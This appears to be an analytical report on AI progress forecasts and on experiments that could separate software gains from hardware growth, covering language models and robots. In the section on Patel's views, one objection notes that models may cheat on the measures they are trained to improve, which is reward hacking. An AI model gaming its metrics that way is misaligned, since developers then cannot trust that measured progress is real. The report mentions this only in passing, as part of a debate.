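Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd says reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked fairly well. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

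The optimists look worse in a small tally of prominent predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026, five of its twelve predictions had been settled, and four of those had failed because they were too optimistic. The failed predictions included AI being smarter than any human and AI writing 90% of code, both by the end of 2025. The optimists do worse here partly because the tally counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd would call it nearly right. The tally also selects prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

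### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and neither is that he had low expectations for software. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the ECI, the old trend was 8.3 points a year and the new one 15.5, so such a forecast would be about 5 points too low after 18 months, equivalent to underestimating effective compute by a factor of a little over two.

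Second, Todd misread how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects another two-point gain from 10% will predict 12% instead of 20%, even with a perfect estimate of future software and hardware.

Todd made a different kind of mistake in his mathematics forecast: he underestimated what existing training methods could do. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. This is closer to the mistake the pessimists may have made.

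Better methods helped produce the faster trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 although growth in compute costs did not speed up, and attributes this to new methods such as scaled-up RL. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it hard to isolate a cause. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, but developers were increasing both RL and compute per answer at the same time.

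Beating a forecast therefore doesn't show that better software caused the progress. Todd originally argued that four drivers would produce fast progress: pretraining, RL, longer thinking and better programs for running agents. Developers scaled up the first three largely by using more compute. Solving the Millennium Prize problem also took a lot of computing. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Even the revenue result is partly tied to hardware, because higher revenue pays for more chips.

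### The AI Futures Project's revision

In November 2026, some of the best-known optimists about the pace of AI progress became more optimistic, mainly because of new evidence about software. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had at first run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

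AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes to the forecasts.

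The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, previously the most optimistic of them, had given even odds of this before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

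Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which included a 1.9-fold acceleration and a guess that AI caused about 80% of it. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, hence the group's estimate that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

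Greenblatt's caution was understandable, because an earlier optimistic scenario had not come true. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) considered a scenario of very fast progress in which scaled-up RL might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by then. Progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

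The November forecast depends heavily on one company's data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The forecasters got a median date of February 2027 for replacing the best researchers when they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, but got mid-2028 when they extended the trend in how much help Anthropic's staff say they get from AI.

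#### How much of the speedup came from research compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but experiments also take compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for testing their ideas. He illustrates this with a formula from Greenblatt:

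software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

If labour and research compute both double, software progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. AI would then have multiplied the rate of progress by less than about 1.45, rather than by 1.7.

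This weakens the case that software could compensate for a hardware slowdown. If Anthropic needed more chips to benefit from its faster researchers, the speedup from AI would have been smaller with a fixed number of chips. But Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives that its research compute grew, and METR's report doesn't establish by how much. The optimists also expect compute to matter. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted that slower growth in training compute and staff would slow progress unless automated research made up for it.

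### Patel and Erdil disagree about software

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who studied training data with Han, also changed his forecast in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

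His reasons mostly concern software. AI has become very good at well-defined mathematics problems, and he thinks AI research suits it even better, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which an experiment can measure, whereas mathematicians want to understand their subject. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

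Patel also suggests that researchers could have found important methods sooner if more of them had been looking. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since its main ingredients were already known. The original transformer experiments used little compute, which is consistent with his argument, but we can't tell from one example whether future discoveries will need as little.

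In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees with sceptics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. His forecast requires narrow progress in AI research to lead to broader abilities. Cindy Wu objected that much of the work in AI research is finding a measure that a model can improve on without cheating. Patel thinks existing measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game, are good enough.

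Ege Erdil remains more cautious, mainly because he doubts that software can improve very far with a fixed stock of chips. In a November 27 interview (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

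Even Erdil seems to have become more optimistic about software. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance of a brief tenfold acceleration from software alone within the next decade. He now gives a 10–20% chance, over the next three years, of a feedback loop that achieves roughly ten years of progress in six months on fixed compute. His median date may have moved too, since he had put the automation of all remote work at around 2045. Full automation may not be the same milestone, but it is probably at least as hard.

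### Dettmers and Nesov so far

Dettmers and Nesov mostly made predictions about later years, so few of them can be scored yet.

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers: scaling lasts one or two more years | December 2026 to December 2027 | No clear slowdown yet |
| Dettmers: improvements from better racks run out | 2026 or 2027 | Still open, though capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year |
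| Dettmers: a small company such as Moonshot AI might produce the best model | None | Moonshot's model led on one index but not on another |
| Nesov: the largest systems could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations | 2026 | No known run that large, though the systems may allow one |
| Nesov: the largest training system costs about $140 billion | 2028 | Open |
| Nesov: compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year | After 2028 | Open, and spending is still rising |

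The forecasts that Todd scored can't count directly against these predictions, because compute is still growing quickly.

One of Nesov's supporting arguments, that the pretrained model limits what reasoning training can achieve, looks weaker than it did in 2025. Since then, FrontierMath scores have more than doubled from an already high level, and AI has solved problems that mathematicians could not. Any limit must be higher than the short experiments of 2025 seemed to suggest, but these results don't rule one out, because developers have also improved their pretrained models.

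### Predictions about robots and cars

Forecasts of physical work have a different record. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median forecast was that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, but language models did so about three years earlier. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but by early 2026 nobody had commercially deployed a robot to fold the full range of ordinary clothes.

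The best-known failed forecast is about self-driving cars. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched its first robotaxi service in June 2025, a small one in Austin with safety monitors in the cars. Waymo was carrying passengers in driverless cars by then, so the technology did arrive, but far later and on a much smaller scale than Musk had predicted.

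Roboticists have sometimes been too pessimistic as well. The creator of the Robot Olympics wrongly expected two of the challenges to need force sensors. That prediction was about particular skills. For predictions about robotaxis and household robots to come true, a machine must work in many places with little supervision, which is much harder and also depends on cost and safety.

The record therefore supports expecting faster progress than most forecasters did on digital tasks whose answers are easy to check. The correction should be smaller for everyday use, where the share of work tasks done with AI was only 1.7 percentage points above the forecast. For robots that must work reliably in homes or on public roads, it makes sense to add several years to the most optimistic dates. The evidence for the robot correction is weaker, because it comes from a few famous predictions and one survey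 question, most of which predate vision-language-action models.

Forecasters may also have become more realistic about robots. Although Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, he expects robots to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, about five years later than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected.

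## Tests that would separate software progress from hardware growth

The forecasts that came true can't show how far software could go on its own, because compute kept growing the whole time. In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers had learned most of what they could from historical records and would now learn more from experiments.

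Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on r, the returns to research. One estimate, based on OpenAI's spending and staff growth, puts r at a little under 1. But if AI multiplies the researchers and not the chips, a standard formula cuts r by two-thirds, though nobody has tested the formula at such extremes. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour replaces compute, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two replace each other fairly easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments must be near frontier size.

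Ho and Whitfill suggested experiments to separate the effects of data and algorithms, measure how much researchers discover with different compute budgets, and test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They warned that fully testing the last point would require a frontier training run, which few companies can afford. One reader doubted that the plan was feasible and wanted instead to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks. That would help predict when AI can do research, but not whether research can continue without more chips.

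### Repeating the ablations at larger scale

An ablation measures a method's effect by training models with and without it. The ablations behind the claim that most gains depend on scale used only small training runs, and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, wants someone to repeat them with far more compute. The key measurement, which Ho and colleagues describe, is how much capability improves at a fixed training budget, for budgets of several sizes.

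Much of this testing is affordable. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²² operations takes about 7,000 chip-hours. That costs about $24,000 at $3.44 an hour, the 2024 rental price Gundlach cites in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. A run of 10²³ operations would cost ten times as much, and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost more than $2 billion.

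The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues predict that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM will grow from about sevenfold in their smallest runs to about 220-fold once the LSTM uses 10²² operations. If larger runs confirm this, pessimists can say that much of past software progress was a by-product of larger training runs. If the advantage levels off at, say, 30-fold, most of the progress seen in released models must have come from something else, such as better data, which would favour the optimists.

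Methods invented since 2023 should be tested the same way, because they are better evidence of what developers can still find. The optimists are right only if these methods add up to a several-fold gain each year at every fixed budget. A gain of 1.5-fold a year that grows only with the size of the run would favour the pessimists.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a small version of this test, because contestants must use the same data and roughly the same model size. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Almost all of the speedup during the contest came from using fewer operations rather than running the chips more efficiently. The gains look similar in models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which supports the optimistic view, though some of the tricks work only at one model size. However, the rate is far below the 7.6-fold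 a year needed to cancel Nesov's slowdown.

### Old and new methods on old and new data

The second experiment needs only four training runs at each scale, one for each combination of old or new method and old or new data. Patel and Han did a fuller version in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, with seven recipes and seven datasets, but they used only small models and ran most combinations only once. They suggest repeating it at larger scales.

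The choice of dataset can make a large difference at that size too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The average score was 60.1 with one collection of web text and 53.2 with another, a larger difference than the paper gets from its own architecture change. Each run takes about 5 × 10²² operations, so four would cost roughly half a million dollars.

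The 2019 dataset in Patel and Han's study has only about 9 billion tokens, so a model scaled up to a trillion training tokens would have to read it more than a hundred times. The new dataset would then give better results partly because it is bigger. Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from data since GPT-2 comes from larger datasets in this way, and guesses that better quality alone contributed a 2- to 4-fold gain. A fair test would therefore also compare the datasets using equal amounts of distinct text.

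The results also depend on the benchmark. In Patel and Han's tests, models trained on the Pile, a later dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored lower than models trained on the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks mostly consist of questions in ordinary English. The models trained on the Pile might score higher on a test of law or programming.

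The optimists' case would be stronger if most of the 12-fold gain from data remained at 10²³ operations, though they would have to count the compute that went into any synthetic data. If the gain from data shrank as training runs grew, and the gain from new methods appeared only in the largest runs, pessimists would have the better case.

### Research teams with different budgets

A third experiment is needed to test whether a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of new methods. An experimenter could ask comparable teams to find ways to train a model with less compute, giving them all the same deadline but randomly assigning them different numbers of chips. The experimenter would then check each team's findings in a larger run.

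Suppose that progress, counted in doublings of efficiency, is proportional to the compute budget raised to the power k. A team with a sixteenth of the chips would then make 6% as much progress if k is 1, 29% if k is 0.45 (the weight in Greenblatt's formula) and 76% if k is 0.1. The closer k is to 0, the more the result would favour the optimists over the pessimists. The test works better with very different budgets, because variation between teams would hide the effect of a twofold difference in chips.

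Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal test would assign labour and compute at random, but this would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of people, which would be cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still, but their answers would only be guesses.

Several groups have built most of what the AI version requires. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems and up to 40 hours on one H100. They designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human attempts to reach the same score, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. TasteVal varies the researcher and fixes the budget,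 whereas this question requires fixing the researcher and varying the budget. *RSIGym* (2026) describes software that counts every training run against an agent's budget and lets the experimenter change the total while keeping everything else the same.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results also suggest that a budget experiment should record the total gain at the deadline as well as how quickly the team reached some fixed score. Since December 2025, the compute advantage of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are reaching the human result much sooner without going much further beyond it. The experiment should also vary the number of chips and not the hours, since 40 hours on one chip allow far more rounds of learning from results than one hour on 40 chips.

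There is little evidence on how compute budgets affect results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI agents that used more of their compute tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 when the agent and model stayed the same. But the agents chose how much to use, and may have used more when their search was already going well. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects on more powerful chips and found no consistent improvement, but it tested only one agent and measured improvement by rating the finished papers.

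Such experiments use little compute compared with a frontier training run, though the gains can be small. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs of 18 models on part of the NanoGPT contest. The longest runs used eight H200 chips for eight days, or about 1,500 chip-hours. In Prime Intellect's earlier project, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 14,000 chip-hours to cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. An experiment that compares budgets would need problems with more room for discovery, or all the teams would get nearly the same results.

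### What a real slowdown would reveal

No experiment can show how a whole industry would adapt over several years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways researchers might work around a shortage of compute, such as predicting more from small experiments or using methods that need less. Only a real slowdown would show how well these work and how fast software improves once compute growth slows.

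The competing predictions differ enough to test. The table assumes that compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year and that software had been improving threefold a year before the slowdown. Like *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, it also assumes that time horizons, which now double every 3.6 months, follow effective compute.

| What software does | Share of the old pace kept | Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth in two years |
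|---|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 27% | 13.6 months | 3.4× |
| Keeps improving threefold a year | 61% | 5.9 months | 17× |
| Makes up the whole difference | 100% | 3.6 months | 100× |

The two years have to start some time after spending levels off, because chips already on order will keep arriving and a new AI model takes months to train and release. In the Whitfill model, software progress then takes one to three years to slow by half. If compute growth slows after 2028, the first AI models that provide much evidence may not appear until 2030 or later.

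Unused ideas could prolong the delay. Ho points out that people could have thought of reasoning training in GPT-2's time, but it would probably have been wasted on such a small model. Laboratories may have other methods they haven't yet used at full scale, and a run of good models after the slowdown might come from these. Outsiders could allow for this by dating each method from the first experiment in which it worked, if companies published those dates.

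Falling chip prices could also mislead observers. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, a flat budget buys 2.7 times as much compute after three years, and anyone who tracked only dollars would credit the resulting progress to software. Correcting for prices is awkward because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the price of compute falls quickly while researchers' wages do not. A better test would count all the operations used for research, including experiments, because a company can enlarge its final training runs by cutting experiments.

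A compute slowdown caused by a shortage of power or chip factories would be a cleaner test than one caused by investors losing interest. If investors stop paying because new models disappoint them, slow progress will have caused the slowdown in compute, and both will slow together even if software progress never depended on chips.

### Matching tests for robots

For robots, the equivalent experiment would give every method the same pretrained VLA, demonstrations and compute. One group of robots might only imitate, another might also learn from human corrections, and a third might practise with RL. Testers would measure success after 1, 3, 10 and 30 hours of robot time, including resets, at the training site and in places the robots had never seen. They would then repeat the experiment with a newer VLA.

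If RL reaches a given success rate in much less robot time with both VLAs, the optimists have good evidence that the method matters. If the newer VLA brings most of the gain and the methods finish close together, robot learning looks more like ordinary scaling. If an advantage disappears in unseen places, that would mean the robots had mainly learned the site. Dong and colleagues compared RL with imitation using a design close to this one, but they didn't test new places or a second VLA.

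Shared benchmarks now cover other parts of it. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, then run two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 such comparisons, all with one type of robot arm.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the simulated RoboColiseum test) extended the idea to four types of robot and 124 real sites, including homes, food courts and factories. In its Open Track, policies get no task-specific training, and each pair is compared on the same robot, instruction, objects and starting layout. In the Fine-tune Track, every policy learns from the same 100 demonstrations per task, so the results show how well each learns from equal data. But the policies start from different pretrained models and train for different lengths of time, so neither track can isolate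 the effect of the learning method.

The rankings agreed only weakly across robots, and a policy's rank in the Open Track poorly predicted its rank after fine-tuning. The best method on one arm may therefore be outperformed on another. Partial credit was also useful, since no policy completed any of the five humanoid tasks but average progress through them ranged from 13% to 23%.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measures speed more directly than either project. A robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins, and the test plots the share of moves finished within a given number of seconds. A dropped item that the robot never recovers counts as a move that never finishes, so the curve levels off below 100%. The best of four models took about seven times as long per move as a person steering the same arm.

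Comparing models by their curves also takes fewer attempts. Detecting a five-point difference in plain success rates would take 600 to 1,500 attempts for each model and object, while 25 to 30 were enough to separate two of the three closest pairs of models by their curves. Most of the robotics papers Arkhangelskiy surveyed used only 10 to 20 attempts per condition.

Short trials can easily leave out human help. *Habilis-β* (2026) uses a protocol closer to factory work, in which the robot repeats a task for an hour without a break. Testers record an intervention every time the robot exceeds the time limit or an operator has to stop it.

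### What would count as keeping pace

For language models, a reasonable standard is that effective compute keeps growing at at least 90% of its old rate for three years after the delays have passed. Based on the figures in the table above, software would have to improve about sixfold a year at a fixed training budget to meet this standard. Growth near 60% of the old rate would mean that software had kept improving at its old pace but had not made up for slower hardware growth, and growth below a third would support the pessimists.

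Time horizons alone can't show whether software is sustaining progress. Measuring another hundredfold increase from the present 27 hours would require tasks that take a person more than a working year, and nobody could time enough people on those. Evaluators would have to combine several measures, including private benchmarks and work whose quality is hard to check automatically, and replace any test once scores pass about 90%. They would also need to periodically retrain models using old and new methods with the same compute, which would show whether the new methods were better.

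Robotics has no comparable record of past progress, but better methods can be measured against the growth of data. Generalist's dataset nearly doubled in about five months, a rate of roughly fourfold a year. In the Tsinghua study, a roughly fourfold increase in training environments halved the shortfall from a perfect score. Better methods would therefore keep pace with data growth if they halved the failure rate every year while the pretrained model, the data and the robot hours per task stayed the same.

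To rule out a lucky demonstration, the standard should cover at least 20 tasks on several types of robot, in places not used in training, and hold for three years. An attempt would count as a failure if a person had to step in or if the robot took more than twice as long as a human operator. More attempts are needed as robots improve. Confirming a fall in failures from 20% to 10% takes about 200 attempts with each version, and confirming a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. That is a lot for one laboratory, but Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 paired comparisons in about six weeks.
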